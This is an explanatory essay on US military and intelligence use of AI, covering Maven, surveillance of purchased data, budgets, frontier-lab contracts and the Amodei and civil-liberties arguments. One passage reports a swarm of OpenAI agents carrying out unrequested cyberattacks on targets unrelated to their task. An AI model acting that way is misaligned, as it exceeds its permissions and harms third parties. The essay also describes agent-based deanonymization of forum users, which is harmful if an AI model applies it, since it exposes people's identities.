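# Does giving democracies' security agencies AI protect or threaten distributed power?

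## What is being bought, and why it bears on who holds power

The US armed forces and intelligence agencies have used artificial intelligence on a growing scale since 2017, when the Pentagon set up a project to search drone footage by computer. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, they also began to buy the general-purpose models behind such chatbots. People who run AI companies, civil-liberties lawyers and government officials disagree about whether this protects democracies from hostile countries or gives their security agencies too much power.

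The *security state* is a country's military, intelligence, policing and border agencies. *Distributed power* is power divided among branches of government, companies, associations and citizens, so that no small group can rule unopposed. The United States is the main case because the leading AI developers and most of the debate are there.

The newest purchases are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026, Matthew Guariglia testified to a congressional subcommittee for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and counted five US companies at the frontier (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). He said a model at the frontier then would probably fall behind within a couple of months.

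### What the agencies use it for

The best-documented system is Maven. It began as a pilot project in 2017, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Palantir, Google and other firms developed software that picked out people and objects of interest in satellite images and drone video. The military later added phone locations, social media, and radar and infrared data. The present version, the Maven Smart System, combines these sources with tools to analyse them, and the Army uses it to follow battles and choose targets. Maven has helped US forces find targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

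It is a short step from finding targets to proposing which ones to strike. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon was reportedly using AI in its campaign against Iran to suggest hundreds of targets, locate and rank them, and assess whether striking them would be legal. Anthropic's model Claude was working inside Maven at the time, where it sped up the analysis of targets and simulated battlefield scenarios. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the proposals are. The only public measure is from 2024, when Maven's software reportedly recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. That measure is two years old and covers only image recognition, so it is weak evidence of how well the later language models perform.

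Language models do a different job. They can summarise transcripts, emails or field reports, or find the few passages that bear on a question, in a fraction of the time an analyst would need. Agencies disclose little about how far they use models this way on intercepted communications, since they may classify their spending on it. But the Pentagon requests money for "AI-enabled intelligence reporting" in its 2027 budget documents, and agencies have a very large amount of material to read.

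Some of that material concerns Americans. *Section 702* is a US law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. *Executive Order 12333*, a presidential order, governs most other US intelligence collection, largely without involving judges. When an agency targets a foreigner under either authority, it also collects the messages that Americans exchange with that person, which lawyers call *incidental collection*. Agencies also make *data-broker purchases*, buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. Data brokers harvest this information from phone apps, cars, advertisers and social media and sell it to whoever pays. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data this way and that the Coast Guard has bought a tool that collects and analyses social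 media feeds.

AI makes the most difference in combining these sources. Guariglia gives the example of a model that infers someone's ties to a particular mosque from visits to its website, some engagement with its posts, and their phone's presence near the building during services. Each fact alone is weak evidence, and no one had to show probable cause to combine them. More generally, he argues that before smartphones, following one person took a great deal of work, and much of people's protection came from that difficulty rather than from any statute. If a machine does the work, it becomes practical to carry out *domestic mass surveillance*, which means collecting or analysing information about a country's own population at large, without suspicion of particular people.

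In cyber operations, the tool is an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it run a program, read the error message, correct the code and try again. Guariglia says such agents have dramatically reduced the skill needed to find security flaws. An agency that finds a flaw can report it so the software's maker can fix it, or keep it to break into someone else's system. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, has kept some flaws for surveillance, and hostile states and criminals later found and used them.

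The Pentagon also wants to use AI in planning. Its goal is a single picture of the battlefield, assembled from military, commercial and public data, that software can use to match available forces to tasks. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the way Uber's algorithms match drivers and passengers in real time. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered that by 2027 the Army have AI-driven command systems in the units that coordinate combat.

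Finally, the Pentagon is paying for drones that communicate with one another and keep attacking after they lose contact with their operators, because an enemy can disable a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for technology that turns a commander's orders into the movements of a drone swarm. One successful entrant plans to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands into instructions for the drones. Such systems are close to *fully autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Autonomous drones do not always work. Those that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made many errors, and fairly basic jamming defeated them.

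### What it costs

Any total for military AI is soft. The Brennan Center says that the Pentagon has allocated at least some $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016. The figure comes from Toh and Ayoub, who word it more cautiously: going by spending forecasts, the costs "could surpass" $75 billion. The examples they give add up to about $66 billion, and they are a mixed lot:

- a contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion
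- a contract with Palantir for data and AI tools, worth up to $10 billion
- about $9 billion that the Air Force plans to spend on autonomous aircraft by 2029
- $25 billion that Congress has appropriated for Golden Dome, a missile shield

The first two figures are ceilings that the Army may never reach. Microsoft did not produce an effective headset, and the Army has since handed the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. Golden Dome will rely on AI to detect missiles, but most of a missile shield is not AI. But the count omits secret programmes and those where AI's role is unclear, which would make it larger if included. It is best read as the rough size of the known programmes that use AI. Nobody outside the government knows what the Pentagon has spent on AI itself.

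The recent requests are firmer, and they rise sharply. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. The Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes more than $74 billion for drones and for defences against them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the proposed budget of one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, at $54.6 billion, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million.

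Most of this sits in a one-off request of $350 billion on top of the regular annual budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has a section on technology and autonomy worth $102.5 billion:

| What the money would buy | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI computing, largely government-owned | 46.0 |
| Drones and other unmanned craft for air, land and sea | 16.9 |
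| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supply networks for drones under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Operators, training and upkeep | 4.3 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Smaller AI projects, including cyber operations and intelligence reporting | 0.5 |

Congress has been much less enthusiastic. In their annual bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, senators offered $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The House Appropriations Committee offered the group $1 billion. These sums are not a final answer to the Pentagon, because its one-off request is separate from the annual bills. But the senators wrote in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*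 that progress depends on steady yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. The table therefore shows what the Pentagon wants, and only a small part of that looked certain in late 2026.

### Who supplies it

Palantir and Anduril, two specialised defence firms, have done best so far. In 2025 Palantir, the lead contractor on the Maven Smart System, took in $903 million in defence revenue and Anduril took in $912 million, both company records. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

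Later, in July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with the frontier developers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on classified networks.

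By late 2026, three of the four companies remained. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's department-wide AI portal at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic lost its place in a dispute over its *red lines*, the uses of its AI that a developer says it will not permit any customer, including governments. In September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (quoted in Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move was complete by early October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

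Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again depend on one model. That is sensible procurement, but it also weakens any single company's red line, because the Pentagon can switch to a rival's model that is already installed.

An agency can have the models and still get little out of them. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer matched four hours of work on government systems, where staff could not yet build agents or connect the model to their email.

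### Two dangers, and purchases that touch both

One danger is domination by a foreign autocracy. The Senate's appropriators name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the adversaries their bill is meant to deter. *Deterrence* is keeping a rival from attacking by convincing it that an attack would fail or bring heavy losses. Many who worry about China in particular want a *democratic lead*, meaning that democracies have more capable AI, and more of the chips that run it, than authoritarian states. They fear both defeat in war and the kind of rule that could follow. Guariglia says the Chinese government already uses AI to combine social media monitoring, camera footage and facial recognition, and can use the result to find dissidents.

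The other danger to distributed power is domestic, and it can be sudden or slow. In the sudden form, the *self-coup*, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power. In the slow form, the executive gains a little more surveillance of its citizens and a little more force each year, without anyone breaking the law openly enough to set off a crisis.

A single purchase can reduce the foreign danger and increase the domestic one. A system that finds a missile crew from phone locations and satellite images can find the organisers of a protest by the same method. Drones that need few operators help a country hold off a larger army, but they also reduce the number of soldiers who would have to cooperate for an unlawful order to be carried out. Government-owned computing protects the Pentagon from suppliers' outages and from suppliers that change their minds about working with it, but it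 also removes one of the points at which a company could refuse.

The clearest example is the Pentagon's request to OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", reported by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The military reason is obvious, because an officer under fire cannot argue with a chatbot that mistakes a question about explosives for a crime. But such a model will seldom refuse anyone with access to it, whatever the order.

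The line between foreign and domestic work is also less sharp than the word "defence" suggests. In the slides where it requests money for drones, the Department of War also requests $1.47 billion for operations along the southern border and $605 million for National Guard mobilisations in Washington, DC. Neither item mentions AI, but both show that the institution buying these tools already has domestic work.

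Leaders of AI companies argue that democracies must lead in military and intelligence AI and arm themselves with it, though some of these leaders would keep a few uses off limits. Civil-liberties groups argue that the same tools strengthen agencies that can turn against citizens, and that existing law does not prevent this. Pentagon officials, with some outside support, hold that elected governments should set the limits and that private suppliers should not add their own.

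Part of this is a disagreement about values, and evidence will not settle it. Much of it, though, turns on five questions of fact:

1. Does a lead in security AI actually deter authoritarian rivals?
2. Are forces that need fewer people easier to misuse?
3. Do tools that agencies buy for use against foreign threats come to be used at home?
4. Can courts, legislatures and watchdogs restrain the agencies?
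5. Do limits at home weaken defence abroad?

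## The developers' case that democracies must lead and be armed

The most fully developed case for arming democracies with AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the one frontier developer that the Pentagon has dropped. He made it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI, and extended it in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic offers its AI to defence and intelligence agencies and the controls he wants on chip exports would hold back its Chinese competitors. But unlike most sellers, he also asks for legal limits on what those agencies may do with AI.

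Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to do whatever a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it might be one or two years away and would very probably arrive within a few, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong. Someone who expects AI to remain a quick but unreliable analyst, like the software that missed most tanks in snow, will find what follows far-fetched. Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how strong AI will get rather than about politics.

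### The steps of the argument

Amodei does not number his premises. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI frees autocrats from needing human enforcers.
2. A country with a large lead in powerful AI could conquer the others.
3. Only AI of comparable strength can counter powerful AI.
4. AI that builds better AI may make a lead permanent.
5. Democratic governments are the best available counterweight to autocracies that have such AI.

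So democracies must stay ahead and arm themselves with AI, "carefully and within limits".

The claim about enforcers starts from present-day dictatorships. Even a ruthless government needs police, soldiers and informers to carry out its orders, and people often have limits to the cruelty they will take part in. Amodei fears that automated surveillance and armed drones would have no such limits, and that a population under them could hardly ever overthrow its rulers. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the same claim about the Chinese Communist Party. Its example is Xinjiang, where security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not have managed. But the Chinese state also used a great many police there, so Xinjiang is better evidence that AI extends the reach of enforcers than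 that it replaces them.

The claim about conquest depends on the size of the gap in AI between countries. Amodei writes that if one country's armed forces owned all the "geniuses" and nobody else had anything like them, a war would resemble one between humans and mice. In June he wrote that a country with 100 million AI geniuses could put 10 million each on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind could then be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

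Amodei is unsure whether nuclear weapons would protect a country from conquest by an opponent with better AI, as many people would argue. He can imagine AI that finds and strikes missile submarines, manipulates the people who run nuclear forces, or hacks the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks a takeover might work through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever reaching a point where a nuclear threat would make sense. He concedes that none of this may be feasible and argues only that the stakes are too high to rely on the nuclear deterrent. This is an argument from caution, so its strength depends on how likely one thinks these scenarios are.

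In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter attack, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a somewhat better model would produce military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. Amodei partly answers this, since he expects AI to speed up weapons research and manufacturing too. But his definition of powerful AI allows that the physical world may slow it down. Factories take time to build even if AI designs them, and the essays do not work out how much of a three-year lead in models would remain after such delays.

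Amodei argues that only AI can counter AI, in reply to people who hope that drones will fight drones, cyberdefence will improve along with cyberattack, and people will learn to resist propaganda. He says each of these defences needs AI about as good as the attacker's, so the outcome depends on who has it. This is most convincing for cyberattacks, where software fights software. It is less convincing for propaganda, because a country can also regulate or ban the app that carries it. The argument is also why he thinks refusing to sell China chips and chip-making tools may be the most important single step. He compares such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons.

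If AI can counter AI, two rivals with equally good AI might keep each other in check. Amodei doubts that the balance would last, because each generation of AI helps to design the next, so whoever gets slightly ahead may gain a permanent lead. Even a stable balance would worry him, because the world could divide into blocs like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which cannot defeat each other but can repress their own people. He has autocratic blocs in mind, but by the same reasoning a bloc that started out democratic could also come to repress its people.

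### Four tools, and which of them democracies may use

Amodei names four uses of powerful AI that could create or entrench an autocracy.

The most visible is the fully autonomous weapon. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by an onboard AI and all coordinated worldwide by a stronger one. Such a force might beat any army, and it could also follow every citizen around. He adds that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and would probably be key to Taiwan's.

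AI good enough to break into any computer could also be used for surveillance, reading the world's electronic communications and making sense of them. A government could get a list of everyone who disagrees with it, including people who had never said so, and suppress pockets of disloyalty before they grew.

On propaganda, he argues that today's chatbots already have a strong hold on some users, citing "AI psychosis" and AI girlfriends. He thinks an AI assistant that had known someone for years could shape all their opinions, and could keep people loyal under repression that would otherwise make them rebel. This is the most speculative of the four, because his examples are individuals who became attached to a chatbot, and they fall well short of showing that AI could keep a population loyal.

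The last tool is what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the chancellor who unified Germany in the nineteenth century. It could advise a government on diplomacy, military strategy and the economy, and on how best to use the other three tools.

Amodei would forbid democracies two of these, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which he calls "entirely illegitimate". He would allow fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice, with great caution, because democracies need them against autocracies. His general rule is that a democracy should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make it more like its autocratic adversaries.

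The rule is attractive but leaves hard cases open. It permits surveillance of foreigners, although this incidentally collects Americans' messages too. Existing law is also not a reliable guide to what counts as acting like an autocracy. Amodei gives the example of a government that records every conversation people have on the street, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. Until now the recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to stop this.

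### Democracies as the second-greatest danger

Amodei also ranks the actors he worries about, in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI
3. Non-democratic countries that have large data centres but do not develop frontier models
4. AI companies, his own included

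So he ranks the governments he wants to arm as a greater danger than Gulf monarchies with large data centres would be. He applies the same claim about enforcers to democracies. They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, which work partly because many people would have to take part, but AI tools need only a few operators. He also notes that these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

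He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs to survive infection but which sometimes attacks the body. The comparison explains how he can want stronger agencies and fear them without contradicting himself. It also suggests that the danger from these agencies is an occasional malfunction in a system that basically works. Civil-liberties lawyers would dispute that, and the comparison does not help decide who is right.

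His main concern is too few "fingers on the button". If a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, they could seize power, whatever office they held. In June he said that trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated force to object to unlawful orders, and he proposed remedies that include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. He does not trust companies to be the safeguard either. He writes that AI will soon be so capable that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it.

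### Two versions of 2028, and a coalition

Anthropic's May paper turns the first half of this argument into advice for Washington. It describes two ways that 2028 could look.

In the good scenario, the United States and its allies enforce their chip controls, stop Chinese developers from copying American models, and adopt AI quickly. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the gap is growing. Democracies write the international rules for AI, and the American advantage deters aggression.

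In the bad version, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state adopts AI faster than its rivals do, and Chinese firms sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world. Chinese military hackers also get further into infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

The argument that a lead of a few months matters rests on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model, which can find software flaws on its own and link them into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. The paper says that a regime with a new capability could field it within weeks. That may be true of hacking, but it is harder to believe of armed forces in general, given that one Pentagon official got far more done with Claude at home than on government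 systems.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt that a lead in AI becomes permanent. It puts American models "at least several months" ahead. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, but they have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries' data centres, and using *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic responds that governments can close these routes, and most of its recommendations are about doing so. The rest concern exporting American AI.

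The paper omits the second half of Amodei's argument, and recommends no limits on what democracies' own agencies may do with AI. It does predict that AI from democracies will protect civil liberties, on the theory that the political system in which developers build AI shapes the rules for it. Yet Amodei had written four months earlier that existing US law was not ready for AI surveillance, a problem that having the best models does not fix.

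The June essay combines the two halves in a plan for a global coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would agree on safety standards, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves, and defend each other with drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. The benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside would grow until, ideally, every country joined.

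This develops the "entente" that Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Autocracies would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. The 2024 version was mostly about the rival powers. In the 2026 version, countries must also reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards against it in order to join.

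Amodei also says that each member would keep full authority over its affairs, which makes the condition hard to enforce. The most likely test case would be the United States, since American companies design the most advanced chips and build the leading models. A coalition could hardly exclude the member that everyone else depends on for them.

Amodei's plan is partly offensive. In January he wanted democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he thought a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also raised the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. If the Chinese government read this, it would have reason to speed up its own AI development. Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In the coalition plan, Amodei's only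 real answer is to make membership attractive.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In January Amodei considered a slowdown in AI development basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, as Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. But in September he called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, drastically so since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task.

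His plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree to limit their pace, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify it.

In November, he still wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted Washington to keep its export controls while it talked to China about safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he had said that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would make sense for both to keep pushing unless there was very strong evidence of danger. On this view, keeping the lead is compatible with pursuing safety, because a country that is ahead has more room to be careful.

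Combining a slowdown with chip controls depends heavily on the controls working. A slowdown is strategically harmless only if the rival cannot use the time to catch up, and Chinese firms have been good at getting round the controls. Slowing down is also in tension with the idea that self-improving AI could make a lead permanent, which on its own is a reason to speed up.

The agents' attacks raise a further problem for the whole case, because Amodei's argument for arming democracies assumes that the armed forces would control the AI they bought. If AI becomes strong enough to override factories, alliances and geography, Bauschard asks, why assume that the United States will still control it? Amodei treats loss of control as a very serious but separate risk, and it is why he wants to slow down. But it also matters here, because an unreliable AI army would be a poor deterrent.

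### What other AI leaders say about limits at home

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a simpler version of the case in the Washington Post in July 2024. He described two possible futures in the opening, which AllSides' *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024) reprints. In one, the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits. In the other, authoritarian states or movements use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option", he wrote. He warned that authoritarian regimes, if they took the lead, would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons (OODA Loop, 2024). Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, reports that he also listed steps for government and industry on security at AI companies, infrastructure, trade diplomacy and international norms.

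The two futures leave out the danger that Amodei ranks second, a democratic government that uses AI to cement its own power. OpenAI's executives have also used "democratic AI" to mean something close to "American AI", but having its maker based in America does not by itself put an AI under voters' control. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI* quotes Altman telling senators that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications.

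By 2026 OpenAI's position had moved much closer to Amodei's. In July it published principles for national security work, in which it said that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and that giving it to any government risks concentrating power. It ruled out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. In August the company promised $5 million in training, support and credits to the public bodies that oversee security agencies (OpenAI, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026).

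OpenAI's wording is looser than it first looks. The company refuses to support "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring at home, so surveillance that a law authorises and limits with some rules might be allowed. On the use of force, it says that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but that people must decide what kinds of target a system may attack, where and for how long. A weapon that met those conditions could still select and attack its own targets, which would make it fully autonomous in the ordinary sense. However, OpenAI says its Pentagon contract forbids directing autonomous weapons.

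Altman's own comments suggest that he worries mainly about power concentrated in a few companies. In *Our principles* (April 2026), he contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people at large hold the power. Governments barely appear in that contrast except as the source of democratic decisions. He has nonetheless pledged not to take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). In Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, he accepted that the US military would do some surveillance of foreigners, and said that he did not like it but that it was not up to him to decide.

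Google changed its position more than either of them. When it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the agreement barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. In 2018 Google also promised to stay out of AI for weapons. A former employee who resigned over Google's later Pentagon deal recalls both commitments in Transformer, an AI news site. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new policy in Google's *Responsible AI*, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and equality.

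The earlier pledges had named things a democracy may not do, which is very different from naming democracy's values. Hassabis is not enthusiastic about a race. About ten days later he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI had to be international because nations would otherwise end up competing. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. That body would deal with the dangers of the models themselves. Hassabis has said much less about what the state does with them. CreatiAI (2026), a news aggregator and so not a strong source, quotes him telling staff in March that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". A month later, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike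 deal* (2026), Google agreed to "all lawful use" of its models by the Pentagon, so it mostly leaves the limits to the law.

*The Technological Republic*, the 2025 book by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska, begins by complaining that Silicon Valley's engineers spent their talents on shopping, advertising and social media, and that some refused military work, although they owed their success to the country that the military protects. It argues that software will decide military power in this century, that America's adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans do, and that engineers therefore have a duty to help. Karp and Zamiska fear that the country will be too doubtful of itself to fight. They say little about the risk that a democracy will turn the software on its own citizens, or about limits to prevent it, which is a large gap in a book by the head of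 the company that runs Maven.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to Amodei on the facts. In *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays from June 2024, he argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and would then improve itself very fast. He thought a lead of a year or two in the resulting superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He expected the US government to take charge of the work, much as it had with the atomic bomb, and thought this necessary. He considered the risk of abuse at home, but had more confidence in the Constitution and the military chain of command than in a private company whose chief executive might control a superintelligence. Amodei thinks a small number of people with AI could get around those safeguards. The two agree almost entirely about China but disagree about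 whether the American system of government can keep superintelligence from being abused.

### Which parts are claims of fact

Amodei favours democracies partly because he values them, as do most of his critics. They object more to how China became the centre of the argument. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that in 2021 and 2022 the worry was that anybody might misuse advanced AI, and that it then narrowed to China as an authoritarian state that must not get there first. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that being authoritarian at home does not make a country a threat to others. Anthropic can point to Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies, and to exports of surveillance technology that help other autocrats. These do real harm to people outside China, though they fall far short of conquest.

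Most of the other steps are claims about how the world works, and evidence can bear on them:

- Whether a lead in AI would make autocracies back down is a question about deterrence, and armed forces had technological leads over their rivals long before AI. The further claim that a lead could mean conquest is harder to test, since no country has yet had powerful AI and a three-year head start.
- The immune-system comparison assumes that weapons and surveillance tools bought against foreign enemies mostly stay pointed at them. Agencies have records that show how often this has been so.
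- "Within limits" assumes that courts, legislatures and inspectors can make the limits hold, or that Congress can pass new laws in time.
- Amodei would have democracies give up mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home while their rivals keep both. He takes it for granted that this would not cost them the contest.

The claim that self-improving AI makes a lead permanent is also an empirical one, but evidence is only starting to appear, and much of it is held inside the companies.

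The claim about human enforcers matters most, because both halves of Amodei's conclusion depend on it. The dangers abroad and at home are as great as he fears if powerful AI would let autocrats do without large numbers of willing people, and smaller if it would not. This premise also has the longest historical record, since soldiers and police have been deciding whether to obey unlawful orders for as long as governments have existed.

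## The civil-liberties case that stronger agencies concentrate power at home

Amodei worries about soldiers and police because an autocrat needs their cooperation, but civil-liberties lawyers worry more about analysts, who have to read a file before anyone can act on it. They argue that American agencies already hold or can buy enough data to learn most people's private business, and that a shortage of people to read it has done much to protect the public. Language models end this shortage. Secrecy then keeps courts and voters from finding out what the agencies do with their new capacity, and people who suspect they are being watched become less willing to protest, report or organise.

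This argument does not depend on superintelligence or on a leader planning a coup. It is therefore easier to check than Amodei's, because researchers can test its main technical claim on existing models.

### The data agencies already have

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, made the fullest version of the case in a March 2026 court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Ashley Gorski of the ACLU signed the brief, which the two groups filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

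Much of the brief lists what the government buys. The company X-Mode paid app developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app, and sold the resulting location data to US military customers. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and see where else any of those phones has been. The National Security Agency and several other military bodies have bought internet traffic records that can show which websites a person visits. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the American phone locations it buys in a separate database, which its staff can search with only internal approval.

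Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 article by a Brennan Center author, describes a traffic database that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and that several branches of the military have reportedly paid to use. Government officials do not really dispute that such data is sensitive. The ACLU and CDT quote a 2022 report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. The report conceded that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had much the same effect.

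### What a language model does to data already held

Agencies were combining their data long before ChatGPT, but older software mostly joined records that shared an identifier, such as a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the material into categories first. A language model can process unsorted reports, transcripts and posts, and it can identify a person from the subjects and style of their writing. An analyst can also start from a characteristic and use the model to search for everyone who has it.

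This matters most for the rules on incidental collection. The same author argues, in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, that these rules depend on human limits:

- **Deletion.** Agencies must delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. A model can draft such justifications in any quantity, and an official who has to sign thousands of them is not much of a check. Analysts may also keep more, on the theory that a model could find something in it later.
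- **Masking.** Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name has to ask for it, and the agency records the request. A model can often work out who the person is from the rest of the report, without any request.
- **Searching.** Restrictions apply when someone types in an American's name or email address. A model that an analyst asks about the organisers of a protest can find a person who never used the word "protest", and nobody has to type that person's name.

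These are predictions about how the rules would fail. The agencies have not disclosed enough for outsiders to know whether the rules are failing in this way. But there is good evidence for the technical claim the predictions rely on, that a model can identify people from context.

### From a phone and a forum account to a political profile

Suppose a nurse in Ohio never discusses politics under her own name. An agency has bought a file of phone location records that includes hers, with no names attached.

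The phone's owner is easy to identify. The phone is at one address at night and at a hospital during working hours, and a utility bill or driving licence record supplies the name. In earlier research on mobile phone data, four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of people. An investigator could always have identified one phone's owner this way, but software can do it for every phone in the file.

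AI may also be able to link her pseudonymous accounts to her. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents could connect such accounts to real people. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They then gave an agent with web search a description of each person drawn from the posts. It correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), got 25 wrong, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. This overstates how often it would identify most people, since users who publish their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25 and 52 percent. The researchers stress that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but that AI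 lowers the cost, which was Guariglia's point about following people.

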